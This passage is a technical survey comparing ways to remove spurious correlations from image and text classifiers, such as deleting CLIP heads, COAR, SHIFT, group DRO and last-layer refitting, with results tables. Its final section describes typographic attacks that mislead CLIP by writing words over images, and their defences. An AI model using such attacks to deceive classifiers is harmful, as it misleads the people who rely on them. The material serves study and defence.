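The top descriptions for one head were all places, including the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro. Other heads specialised in colours, counting or letters. Some had no obvious theme, such as one whose list included Samoa, "urban nostalgia" and the letter K. Researchers have since switched off text-reading heads to stop typographic attacks.

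### Deleting the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used the labels to mark by hand the heads that seemed to specialise in geography or setting. They replaced each marked head's direct contribution with its average and tested zero-shot classification on Waterbirds. As a control, they ablated ten random heads five times and reported the best result.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, random heads | Worst group, location heads |
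|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 76.7 | 83.8 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 73.1 | 84.2 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 77.0 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

Removing location heads produced a large gain of 25 points on ViT-L. It also beat removing random heads in every model, even though the random result was the best of five attempts. But that best random choice gained ten points on ViT-L, so trial and error can apparently find part of this repair without any labels.

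Worst-group accuracy hides some of what happened. The next table gives accuracy before and after the repair for each group:

| Group | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

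The repair made ViT-H much less dependent on the background, even though its worst-group accuracy, still 43%, makes it look like a near failure. The accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land fell from 33 points to 19, and the gap for landbirds fell from 25 points to 10. The remaining problem is mostly that ViT-H predicts "landbird" too often on any background. Moving the threshold between the two classes might correct that, and it wouldn't require understanding the model's heads.

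All of these figures come from a task in which places are irrelevant by design. Someone using CLIP to sort holiday photographs by location would want to keep the heads that were deleted here, so deleting them repairs the model for one use, not in general.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) raises a more specific objection. Some of CLIP's components represent the background alone, while others represent its association with a kind of bird, such as water with waterbirds. To separate them, the researchers had the model classify the background instead of the bird and looked at which components contributed. The components that represented the association responded to patches of both the bird and the background. TextSpan's labels don't distinguish the two types, so a person reading them will interpret most of the heads as background heads. Deleting those heads removes CLIP's information about backgrounds,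 even though the association causes the bias.

### Splitting heads into singular vectors

A head may also carry useful information alongside the background. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore divide each head further. Their method, SITH, applies singular value decomposition to the head's matrix W, which rewrites the head's effect on a token z as

σ_1·(u_1·z)·v_1 + σ_2·(u_2·z)·v_2 + …

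Each term takes the token's component along the direction u_j, multiplies it by the strength σ_j, and outputs the result along the direction v_j. A head in ViT-L has 64 such terms, so the 64 heads in the last four layers have 4,096 in total. Setting one σ_j to zero deletes one term and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

SITH describes a direction v_j as a weighted sum of five phrases from ConceptNet, a database with more than 1.3 million concepts. It chooses the phrases one at a time, each for its closeness to the part of v_j that the earlier phrases don't account for. Phrases similar to those already chosen get a bonus, because without it the lists tend to be incoherent. In the head that TextSpan had labelled with the Arizona desert and Rio de Janeiro, one vector was described as "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

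Because there were 4,096 such lists, Gentile and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate each one from 1 to 5 for how strongly it related to background or location. They then set σ to zero for every vector rated 3 or higher.

| CLIP ViT-L on Waterbirds | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular vectors deleted | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
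| Background singular vectors deleted | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The random control, which deletes the same number of vectors and averages five runs, shows that the choice of vectors matters. The advantage over deleting whole heads is less certain. Gentile and colleagues recomputed the TextSpan result by setting heads to zero, to match how their own method treats vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues had instead replaced the heads with their averages and reached 72.9% on the worst group and 84.2% overall, both better than SITH's results. The deletion method can therefore matter as much as whether it targets heads or individual vectors.

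SITH's main practical advantage is that it works from the weights, so it doesn't need activations from a large image collection, although its labelling step subtracts an average image vector computed from such a collection. The language model's ratings also replace hand-labelling of heads.

The same paper contains a rare comparison with a trained repair, Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained to respond less to violent and sexual content. The researchers used SITH to weaken CLIP's response to the same content, then measured how often the model retrieved the matching safe item in its top ten results.

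| Model | Safe text query | Safe image query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 75.1 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| SITH | 74.5 | 77.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

SITH barely changed the results on unsafe queries, which the repair targets, while Safe-CLIP's training improved them a great deal. Safe-CLIP did worse on safe queries. It also started from a different CLIP model, which may explain part of both differences.

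### Concepts in the final embedding

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, decompose only the final image vector, not the heads. They use singular value decomposition on the vectors of many images to find the 50 main directions of variation, then rotate these directions with Varimax, a method from factor analysis.

The rotation affects whether deleting one concept damages another. Suppose half of the images vary only in how much water they show, and the other half only in how clearly they show a bird. The decomposition may return "water plus bird" and "water minus bird" as its two directions. Together these capture both concepts, but deleting either direction damages both. Varimax searches for the rotation in which each image scores high on a few directions and close to zero on the others, which in this case gives one direction for water and one for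 birds.

To find the spurious concepts in Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues wrote captions that combined kinds of bird with kinds of background, and found the captions closest to each concept. If these shared a background but named different birds, they treated the concept as spurious. They then rebuilt each image vector without those concepts. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour and the spurious feature is eyeglasses, were:

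| Image vector | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5 | 39.0 | 78.1 | 74.9 |
| Rebuilt without spurious concepts | 89.6 | 60.7 | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The paper describes the Waterbirds result as a 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy, meaning 22.6 percentage points, from 38.1% to 60.7%. The middle row is a useful control because it shows that compressing the vector to 50 concepts contributed less than one point of the gain. The other two groups tested the effect of deleting random heads or singular vectors, but these researchers did not delete random concepts or compare their method with any other way of reducing the bias.

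On CelebA, there was little to repair, and deleting the eyeglasses concepts added only 0.2 points to the worst group's accuracy once the vectors had been compressed. In a third test, on camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, deleting concepts tied to location raised accuracy from 6% to 19%, which is still too low to be useful.

### Editing without naming anything

All three methods rely on descriptions that people or language models can read. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) choose components to delete without describing them. Their method, COAR, estimates from experiments how much each component helps or hurts a given prediction.

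In a ResNet-50, the components are 22,720 filters, the small blocks of weights in its convolutional layers. COAR switches off a random 5% of them, runs an image through the network and records the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. After many random ablations (100,000 for the ImageNet model), it fits a linear regression:

margin ≈ b + the sum of w_i over the filters left on

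If w_i is −0.3 for an image, filter i lowers the margin by about 0.3 when it is on, so switching it off should help. This is an approximation because the network is not linear. On new random ablations, the correlation between the predicted and true margins was 0.65. Estimating the filters' effects by switching them off one at a time, a more obvious method, gave a correlation of 0.34.

To plan an edit, the researchers choose a few target images that the model should handle better and a few reference images whose predictions should stay the same. For each filter they compute

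τ_i = (average w_i on target images − average w_i on reference images) / standard error of the difference

which is the statistic of an ordinary t-test. They then switch off the k filters with the most negative τ. These are the filters that hurt the target images most compared with the reference images.

For Waterbirds, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the dataset, then took ten training images of waterbirds on land as targets and ten from the other groups as references. Switching off 210 filters, or 0.9% of the total, raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, where the worst group was blond men, switching off 26 filters raised worst-group accuracy from 47% to 85%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell by five points.

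COAR also reduced errors that had a clear trigger. Shah and colleagues trained a network on small images in which half of the aeroplanes carried a blue square. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%, and switching off 25 filters raised it to 84%. In a CLIP model, deleting 300 of 82,944 weight vectors raised accuracy under real typographic attacks from 54% to 86%.

Shah and colleagues consider the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA comparable to those of specialised training methods, which is a little generous for Waterbirds. They chose k by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so they used group labels in much the same way as Just Train Twice, which scores nearly four points higher. Group DRO does better still. COAR changes a finished model without training it, but running an image through a network tens of thousands of times also takes considerable compute.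 The Waterbirds test also lacks a control that switches off 210 random filters. The researchers expect that deleting components is not the best way to edit a model, but their estimates were good enough to guide an edit, which is what they wanted to test.

### Whether the descriptions are needed

COAR's results show that a repair can work even when nobody knows what the deleted components represent. Some components may not represent anything simple. Shah and colleagues looked at the images for which each filter mattered most. For some filters, these images shared a clear theme, such as purple flowers or watch faces, but for others they had little in common.

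COAR uses examples instead of descriptions. It needed pictures of waterbirds on land to choose which filters to switch off, and a larger labelled set to decide how many. Gandelsman and colleagues only needed to know that backgrounds were the problem. Descriptions are therefore most valuable when the failing group is missing from the data or unlabelled. If labels exist, an engineer can choose components by their measured effects instead, but could also use the same labels to retrain part of the model.

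Descriptions also help people decide which side effects to test for. Someone who deletes heads labelled with places knows to check whether the model can still recognise places. Without labels, as when deleting 210 unnamed filters, they have to test everything or hope that average accuracy would reveal any damage.

A direct test would compare deleting components chosen by their descriptions with deleting the same number, from the same model, chosen by their measured effect. None of these image studies did this, but research on text classifiers comes closer.

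### Sparse features in a text classifier

*FIND* (2020) describes an early attempt to let people disable features in a text classifier. Crowdworkers looked at a word cloud for each feature and judged which class it suggested, and the researchers disabled the feature if the majority disagreed with the classifier's weights. This reduced gender bias without much loss of accuracy when the classifier predicted occupations from a dataset of biographies, but it made gender bias worse on two datasets of abusive comments.

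Part of the problem was that many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and gendered. (Some features in the biographies were also mixed, responding to phrases such as "his surgical expertise".) One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, whatever else it detected. This removed 18 of 30 features on average and reduced the bias on almost every measure. When features mix two concepts, the person disabling them has to either leave some of the bias or, as here, delete more than half of the model's features.

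A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such mixtures. It rewrites a layer's activations h as

h = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + error

where each d_j is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and f_j is how strongly that feature is active. For any one text, most of the f's are zero. Deleting feature j means subtracting f_j·d_j, which changes nothing in texts where the feature is inactive. P-ClArC, by contrast, shifts clean images too unless the user adds a condition.

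In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues build a repair called SHIFT on this. They use Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, and make the fault as severe as possible by choosing training examples in which gender predicts the profession perfectly, as it would if every professor were a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier that reads a language model's activations can then score perfectly by learning either one. SHIFT has four steps:

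1. Train the classifier on the biased biographies.
2. Find the sparse features with the largest causal effect on its answers.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and mark the features that are irrelevant to the profession.
4. Delete the marked features and, optionally, retrain the classifier on what remains.

Some of the influential features responded to medical or academic terms, while others detected the word "he" or female names. The person applying SHIFT deletes the second group. They don't need biographies of male nurses or female professors to do this, so SHIFT can in principle repair a bias even when the data contains no counterexamples.

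The comparisons in this line of work differ mainly in what information they allow:

| Classifier | How researchers obtain it | Information beyond the biased training set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Train on the biased set | None |
| Concept bottleneck probing | Make the classifier rely on a list of named concepts | The list of concepts |
| SHIFT | Delete the features that a person marks as irrelevant | The person's judgement |
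| SHIFT with retraining | Do the same, then retrain the classifier | The person's judgement |
| Feature skyline | Delete the features with the largest measured effect on gender | Balanced biographies with labels |
| Neuron skyline | Do the same with neurons | Balanced biographies with labels |
| Oracle | Train on balanced data | Balanced biographies with labels |

The researchers then test each classifier on balanced biographies. They record how often its answer matches the person's profession, which should be high, and how often it matches the person's gender, which should be close to 50%. The oracle is an upper bound. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons well enough for a person to judge them, so for the neuron skyline they chose neurons using the balanced data instead, which they call an unfair advantage.

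Like COAR, the feature skyline selects what to remove by measured effect and ignores meaning. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the SHIFT experiment with the skyline in place of human judgement, trying every number of deleted features from 1 to 200. The repaired classifier depended less on gender than one made by concept bottleneck probing, and deleting the features contributed more than any other step. So human-readable descriptions were unnecessary here as well. But the skyline requires balanced biographies, and anyone who has them can train the oracle on them instead, so the repair is useful only as an experiment. SHIFT is only worth using when balanced data is missing and a person has to judge which features to delete.

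A more recent method reduces the work of finding the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trains a sparse linear classifier on the features and ranks them by the size of their weights, and a person then picks out those related to gender. Its tests cover three language models and include a plain linear probe on the same sparse features, with the irrelevant ones set to zero. This baseline is useful because it tests whether the more elaborate way of finding features is needed.

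### Scoring sparse autoencoders by the bias they remove

SHIFT has also become a way to grade sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the choice of features and applies the procedure to Bias in Bios and to Amazon reviews. The score is

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where the A's are the accuracies of the repaired classifier, the biased one and the oracle. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the oracle 95% and the repaired classifier 85%, then S is 25/35, or 0.71. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same kind of score to test whether several autoencoders together isolate gender better than one.

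A high score means an autoencoder has separated the spurious feature from the useful ones. It is weak evidence that sparse features are a good way to remove bias, because the score compares autoencoders only with each other, not with retraining or removing a single direction.

The score is also unreliable when the original model barely has the fault. If the biased classifier scores 94% and the oracle 95%, a one-point change in the repaired classifier's accuracy changes S by 1.0. This seems to have happened when Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues adapted the score to images in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026). They trained probes on Waterbirds using activations from DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and captions, as CLIP does) and a standard vision transformer. The models did not seem to pick up the link between birds and backgrounds. The score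 was noisy and uninformative, so they dropped it from their vision benchmark.

Dhimoila and colleagues mention this only briefly and offer no explanation. The finding suggests that a simple classifier on top of a good pretrained model may sometimes avoid the shortcut without any repair, although zero-shot CLIP and fine-tuned ResNets clearly use it. For future tests of sparse features in vision, Dhimoila and colleagues suggest other known or artificial correlations, such as digits whose colour is tied to their label.

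## Repairing spurious correlations without interpretability

Most methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on spurious features give more weight to some training images, create new ones, or refit the final layer, without examining the classifier's components. A component-based repair is worth using only if it matches these methods when both have the same information, or works where they can't.

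### Group DRO

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images, where the loss on an image is high if the model gives the correct label a low probability. So few Waterbirds images show a waterbird on land that a model can get them wrong at little cost. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

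Here θ stands for the model's weights, and L_g is the average loss on the training images in group g.

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm gives each group an importance q_g. During training, it multiplies q_g by exp(η·L_g), where L_g is the group's loss and η is a step size, then rescales the q's to sum to one. Suppose two groups start with equal importance and have losses of 0.1 and 1.1. With η = 1, the second group's importance rises to 0.73 and the first's falls to 0.27. Real step sizes are much smaller, so the shift is gradual.

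The method needs a group label for every training image. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, there are 162,770 training images to label, and only 1,387 of them show blond men.

A large network can fit its training images perfectly, which leaves every group's loss close to zero and gives group DRO nothing to correct. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ordinary training scored the same. It worked well only when the researchers prevented a perfect fit by stopping training early or heavily penalising large weights. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant, so that training focuses more on small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

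After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. The simpler method of sampling every group equally often reached 88.0% and 83.3%.

### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* avoids labelling the training images by group. It trains a first model briefly and collects the images that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with

loss = λ · (sum of losses on the collected images) + (sum of losses on the rest)

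where λ is greater than one. The first model tends to learn the easy shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly images where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds, the collected images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These made up 19% of the collection but only about 1% of the training set.

Only the mix of groups in the collection seems to matter. Swapping each collected image for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by just 0.7 points. The first model is in effect a rough way of guessing group labels.

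The method reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, but it used group labels on a validation set to choose λ and the training length. Tuning for average accuracy instead lowered the results to 62.5% and 40.6%. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set, but accuracy fell to 76% with half as many.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a simpler method. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small set of validation images. This set includes every image from the smallest group and an equal number sampled at random from each of the others. They repeat the fit with ten random samples and average the weights, using a penalty to set the less useful weights to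 zero.

This reached 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about the same as group DRO, without group labels on the training images. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

The method's results depend on the details, though. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) repeated the method with one balanced sample and no penalty, using 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They got 89.7% on Waterbirds but only 62.8% on CelebA.

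In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that refitting the last layer can work surprisingly well without group labels. In some cases, balancing the classes accounted for a significant gain by itself.

### What ordinary training already learns

Deep feature reweighting can only work if the layers before the last already represent the bird well. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds cut out against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

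| Training images whose background matches the bird | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could still recognise one when the land behind it was replaced with grey. It did almost as well on these grey-background images as a network trained only on them, which scored 95.5%.

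These networks had been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. But results were similar without this pretraining, on images made of two pictures stacked together. The lower picture, for example a car or a truck, determined the label, and a handwritten 0 or 1 above it served as a shortcut. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. Even so, a refitted last layer could often identify the lower picture. The exception was when the digit always matched the label and the lower picture was much harder to recognise than a digit, as with cars and trucks.

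Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the model learns adequate features but weights them badly. In the formula for a class score, the activations φ represent the bird well enough, but the weights w on the background are too large. On this view, deleting a head that represents water helps because the last layer relied on it too much, not because the head is broken. Refitting the last layer corrects the weights directly, keeps the information about water for other tasks, and requires no search for the responsible component.

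Refitting the last layer isn't enough to fix every fault. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, and when the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classifies images by shape only 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%. Much of the reliance on texture must therefore come from the earlier layers.

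### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods create training images with generative models. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) cut out the bird in each training image and used an image model to generate four new backgrounds, such as a lake or a forest. It first trained a network to represent the same bird similarly on different backgrounds, then trained it with group DRO. The network reached 92.5% on Waterbirds.

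They list deep feature reweighting at 92.3% in their own comparison, so the two are effectively tied. Sagawa and colleagues reported a standard error of 1.1 points for their 91.4%. Without the first stage, accuracy was 89.6%, below the 91.6% listed for group DRO on the original images, so the new backgrounds did not help by themselves. The full method had a clearer advantage on MetaShift, which tests models on cats and dogs in unfamiliar settings, scoring 81.7% compared with 78.3% for the next best method.

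*SAGE* uses no group labels. Luo and colleagues cluster the images of each class by their CLIP vectors, and on Waterbirds these clusters closely match the background (93.7% purity). An image generator then produces more pictures for the rare clusters, along with a balanced set for refitting the last layer. Accuracy reached 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA. Most of the gain on Waterbirds came from refitting the last layer. The extra training pictures alone raised accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5%, while refitting on generated images alone raised it to 85.9%.

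Luo and colleagues also tested medical images, in which hair or gel bubbles appear beside some skin lesions. On these images, the method scored 57.8% on a measure where random guessing would score 50%, and group DRO scored 36.4%.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines group DRO with a penalty based on directions in the network's representations. The method averages the representations of each group. Comparing the averages for the same type of bird on different backgrounds gives a spurious direction, and comparing those for different types of bird on the same background gives a core direction. Training pushes the last layer's weights away from the spurious direction and towards the core direction. The method is similar enough to RR-ClArC that one could call it interpretability-driven. It scored 91.2% on Waterbirds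 and 91.4% on CelebA.

Unlearning methods train an existing model to drop an association. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts images into a set to retain, where the object appears without its usual background, and a set to forget, where the background appears without the object. Training preserves correct answers on the first set and makes the model less likely to report the object on the second. For a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.9% to 79.6%. Fine-tuning reached 77.1%, but its average accuracy was only 81.3%, compared with 90.9% after unlearning.

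Published baselines for the same method vary a lot. Park and colleagues report 78.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 13 points below its original result. Sagawa and colleagues got a similar 76.9% with standard settings, so weak regularisation may explain the gap. Weak regularisation might also help explain the 63.6% that Yang and colleagues reported when they compared group DRO with their rank-one edits. A method reported to beat group DRO may therefore have beaten only a poorly tuned version of it.

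### The repairs side by side

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent. An asterisk marks an interpretability-driven repair. Rows with the same letter start from the same kind of model, so their accuracies are reasonably comparable if the reader also considers how much information each method used. Rows with a dash have no suitable row to compare with.

| Set | Repair | Model | Group labels used | Knowledge of the spurious feature assumed | Retraining | Worst group |
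|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | ResNet-50 | None | None | None | 74.9 |
| A | Group DRO | ResNet-50 | Training and validation | Background of every image | Whole network | 91.4 |
| A | Just Train Twice | ResNet-50 | Validation | Background of validation images | Whole network, twice | 86.7 |
| A | Deep feature reweighting | ResNet-50 | Validation | Background of validation images | Last layer | 92.9 |
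| A | Background randomization | ResNet-50 | Training and validation | Background of every image | Whole network | 92.5 |
| A | Clusters and generated images | ResNet-50 | None | None, if clusters follow the feature | Whole network and image generator | 89.5 |
| A | Penalty on the spurious direction | ResNet-50 | Training | Background of every training image | Whole network | 91.2 |
| A | Filters switched off with COAR* | ResNet-50 | 20 training images, and validation | Examples of the failing group | None | 83 |
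| B | None | CLIP ViT-L | None | None | None | 47.7 |
| B | Location heads deleted* | CLIP ViT-L | None | Named in words | None | 72.9 |
| B | Background singular vectors deleted* | CLIP ViT-L | None | Named in words | None | 70.6 |
| C | None | CLIP ResNet-50 | None | None | None | 44.9 |
| C | Group DRO | CLIP ResNet-50 | Training | Background of every training image | Yes | 73.7 |
| C | Unlearning | CLIP ResNet-50 | Images sorted by bird and background | Background cues | Yes | 79.6 |
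| – | Concepts deleted from the final vector* | CLIP ViT-B/32 | None | Named in captions | None | 60.7 |
| – | Rank-one edits* | ResNet-34 | None, but ten cleansed images | What to remove from each image | Weight edits only | 69.2 |

SHIFT and the direction-removal methods are missing because their main tests used other data.

COAR is the most direct comparison because it also uses validation labels. On Waterbirds, it trails both Just Train Twice and deep feature reweighting. Its weaker starting model may explain part of the difference, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that deep feature reweighting depends little on the starting model. On CelebA, COAR's 85% beats Just Train Twice and is about three points below deep feature reweighting.

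The ResNets trained on thousands of labelled Waterbirds images, while the CLIP model trained on none of them. The 20-point gap between deleting CLIP's location heads and refitting a ResNet's last layer therefore doesn't show that interpretability-based repair is the worse method.

### Whether doing without labels and retraining is an advantage

The head deletions by Gandelsman and colleagues have the advantage of needing neither group labels nor retraining, but COAR and some newer component-removal repairs need at least one of the two. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes repairing a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors by removing groups of concepts found from training images with water and land backgrounds. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose by 23%, compared with 5% for a sparse autoencoder. But anyone with such a classifier and images sorted by bird and background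 could refit the last layer instead.

Skipping labelling and last-layer refitting also saves less time than it might seem. At five seconds per image, labelling the 532 balanced images would take about 45 minutes. Once the network has processed the images, refitting its last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images. Someone who can find enough pictures of the failing group has little reason to avoid either step.

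Testing a repair requires group labels too. Deleting location heads helped ViT-L far more than ViT-H, and the researchers could tell only because the test images had group labels. An engineer who tests a repair therefore needs some group-labelled images anyway, and could use part of them for the repair itself. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly argue that people who have group labels for tuning should use them to train a better model.

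The case for removing components is stronger when the list of classes keeps changing, because a refitted last layer works only for the classes it was fitted on, while an edited CLIP encoder can also be used with new ones.

### Whether naming the bias supplies the same information

Group labels identify the spurious feature and the images that contain it. Saying "the background is irrelevant" identifies only the feature, but CLIP can often estimate the group label of each training image by comparing the image with the captions "a water background" and "a land background". The unlearning method similarly uses a language model to suggest background cues and a detector to mark the images that contain them.

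Anyone who can name the bias and has images labelled by class could therefore run group DRO or deep feature reweighting on estimated group labels. The estimates would contain errors, but the resulting model would be a fairer baseline than an unrepaired one for a repair guided by words. Component removal has a clear advantage only when there are no suitable labelled images, as in zero-shot classification.

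Even then, a better prompt might work instead. In zero-shot classification, the text vectors are the last layer, so rewriting a prompt changes the same weights that deep feature reweighting refits. The prompts may contribute to the fault, because the class names "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the names of the backgrounds. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports that on Waterbirds, background patches matched the text better than the bird did in all four groups. Prompts that name gulls, pelicans and mallards might reduce the problem. The same paper mentions earlier work on finding prompts that make CLIP rely less on spurious cues.

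For some repairs, changing the text vectors has exactly the same effect. Let b be a direction of length one that represents the background, x an image vector and t a text vector. Removing b from the image gives the score

t·(x − (b·x)b) = t·x − (t·b)(b·x) = (t − (t·b)b)·x

The right-hand side is the score for the original image after removing b from the text vector. Suppose the "waterbird" vector minus the "landbird" vector is (2,1), where the first number measures the bird and the second the background. A waterbird on land has the image vector (1,−3), so the difference in scores is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model answers "landbird". Removing the background from either the image vector or the text difference changes the score difference to 2, and the model answers correctly. The equivalence holds as long as nobody rescales the text vectors afterwards. Zhao and colleagues' deletion of concepts from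 the final image vector is essentially this type of repair, so editing the text vectors would have the same effect without changing the image encoder.

Deleting heads could achieve something that no prompt can. Two heads may write to the same direction, one in response to the background and the other in response to the bird. Deleting one head removes only its contribution, but a text vector acts on the sum of both and can't separate them. Comparing head deletion with prompts would show whether it has this advantage in practice. The random controls that Gandelsman and colleagues and Gentile and colleagues ran show that choosing heads by what they do works better than choosing them at random, but not that it works better than choosing the class names more carefully.

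## Typographic attacks on CLIP and trained defences

Researchers already knew that classifiers can rely on backgrounds when they began looking for the components responsible, but they found CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks by studying its neurons. Goh and colleagues saw that many of these neurons respond to written words and reasoned that a written word could mislead the model. The general defences that followed came mostly from training on examples and made no use of those neurons.

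### Neurons that respond to words

Goh and colleagues worked mainly on a mid-sized CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder. For each neuron in its last convolutional layer, they looked at a feature visualization, along with the photographs and the images of English words that activated the neuron most. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". They call such neurons multimodal. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 38 interpretable, while nine responded to several unrelated things and three they could not interpret.

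Another neuron responded both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Later layers receive only the neuron's activation, which is high in either case. OpenAI showed that dollar signs written over a picture of a dog could make the model answer "piggy bank".

To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet images. Before they added the text, a classifier trained on CLIP's activations labelled 74.2% of the images correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's answer changed to the target class.

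| Target class | Text | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through neurons, but they found "shark", "pizza" and "iPod" by trying short class names, which requires no access to the model's internals.

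Interpretability also deserves a little less credit for the discovery than it usually gets. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first observed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team discovered that the model was using text to classify images. Interpretability did provide the diagnosis, but someone might have found the same fault by simply pasting words onto pictures.

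### Why training on captions teaches a model to read

CLIP is trained to match each picture with its own caption. The caption for a photograph of a tin labelled "peas" may well mention peas, so an encoder that recognises the lettering will match more pairs correctly. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suggest that this is why CLIP confuses written words with objects, since the text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names. The training does little to make the model distinguish the word from the object.

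They tested how closely CLIP connects written words and the things they name, using only its image encoder. They rendered each class name as a picture of text and had the encoder match photographs to these pictures. It chose the right name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, compared with less than 0.3% for random guessing.

CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings typed into its text encoder. It picked the right string out of 20,000 about 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. A random string has no meaning, so CLIP must encode spelling at least partly separately from what words refer to. This suggested that a repair might remove the spelling information and keep the rest.

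Hufe and colleagues switch off the attention heads that read text, which not every user would want. Given a photograph of a single word and 1,000 possible answers, the unmodified model chose correctly 69% of the time, and this ability helps with packaging and documents. The team recommends its modified models for uses where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of recognising text.

### A projection that removes spelling

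Materzyńska and colleagues leave both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and multiply their output vectors by a learned matrix W, which reduces 512 numbers to 256. Each training example contains an ImageNet photograph, a caption naming its object, a random word or letter string, and a copy of the photograph with that string written on it. The loss is roughly

loss = mismatch(photo with the string, original photo) + mismatch(either photo, caption) − mismatch(photo with the string, the string itself) + γ·‖I − WWᵀ‖

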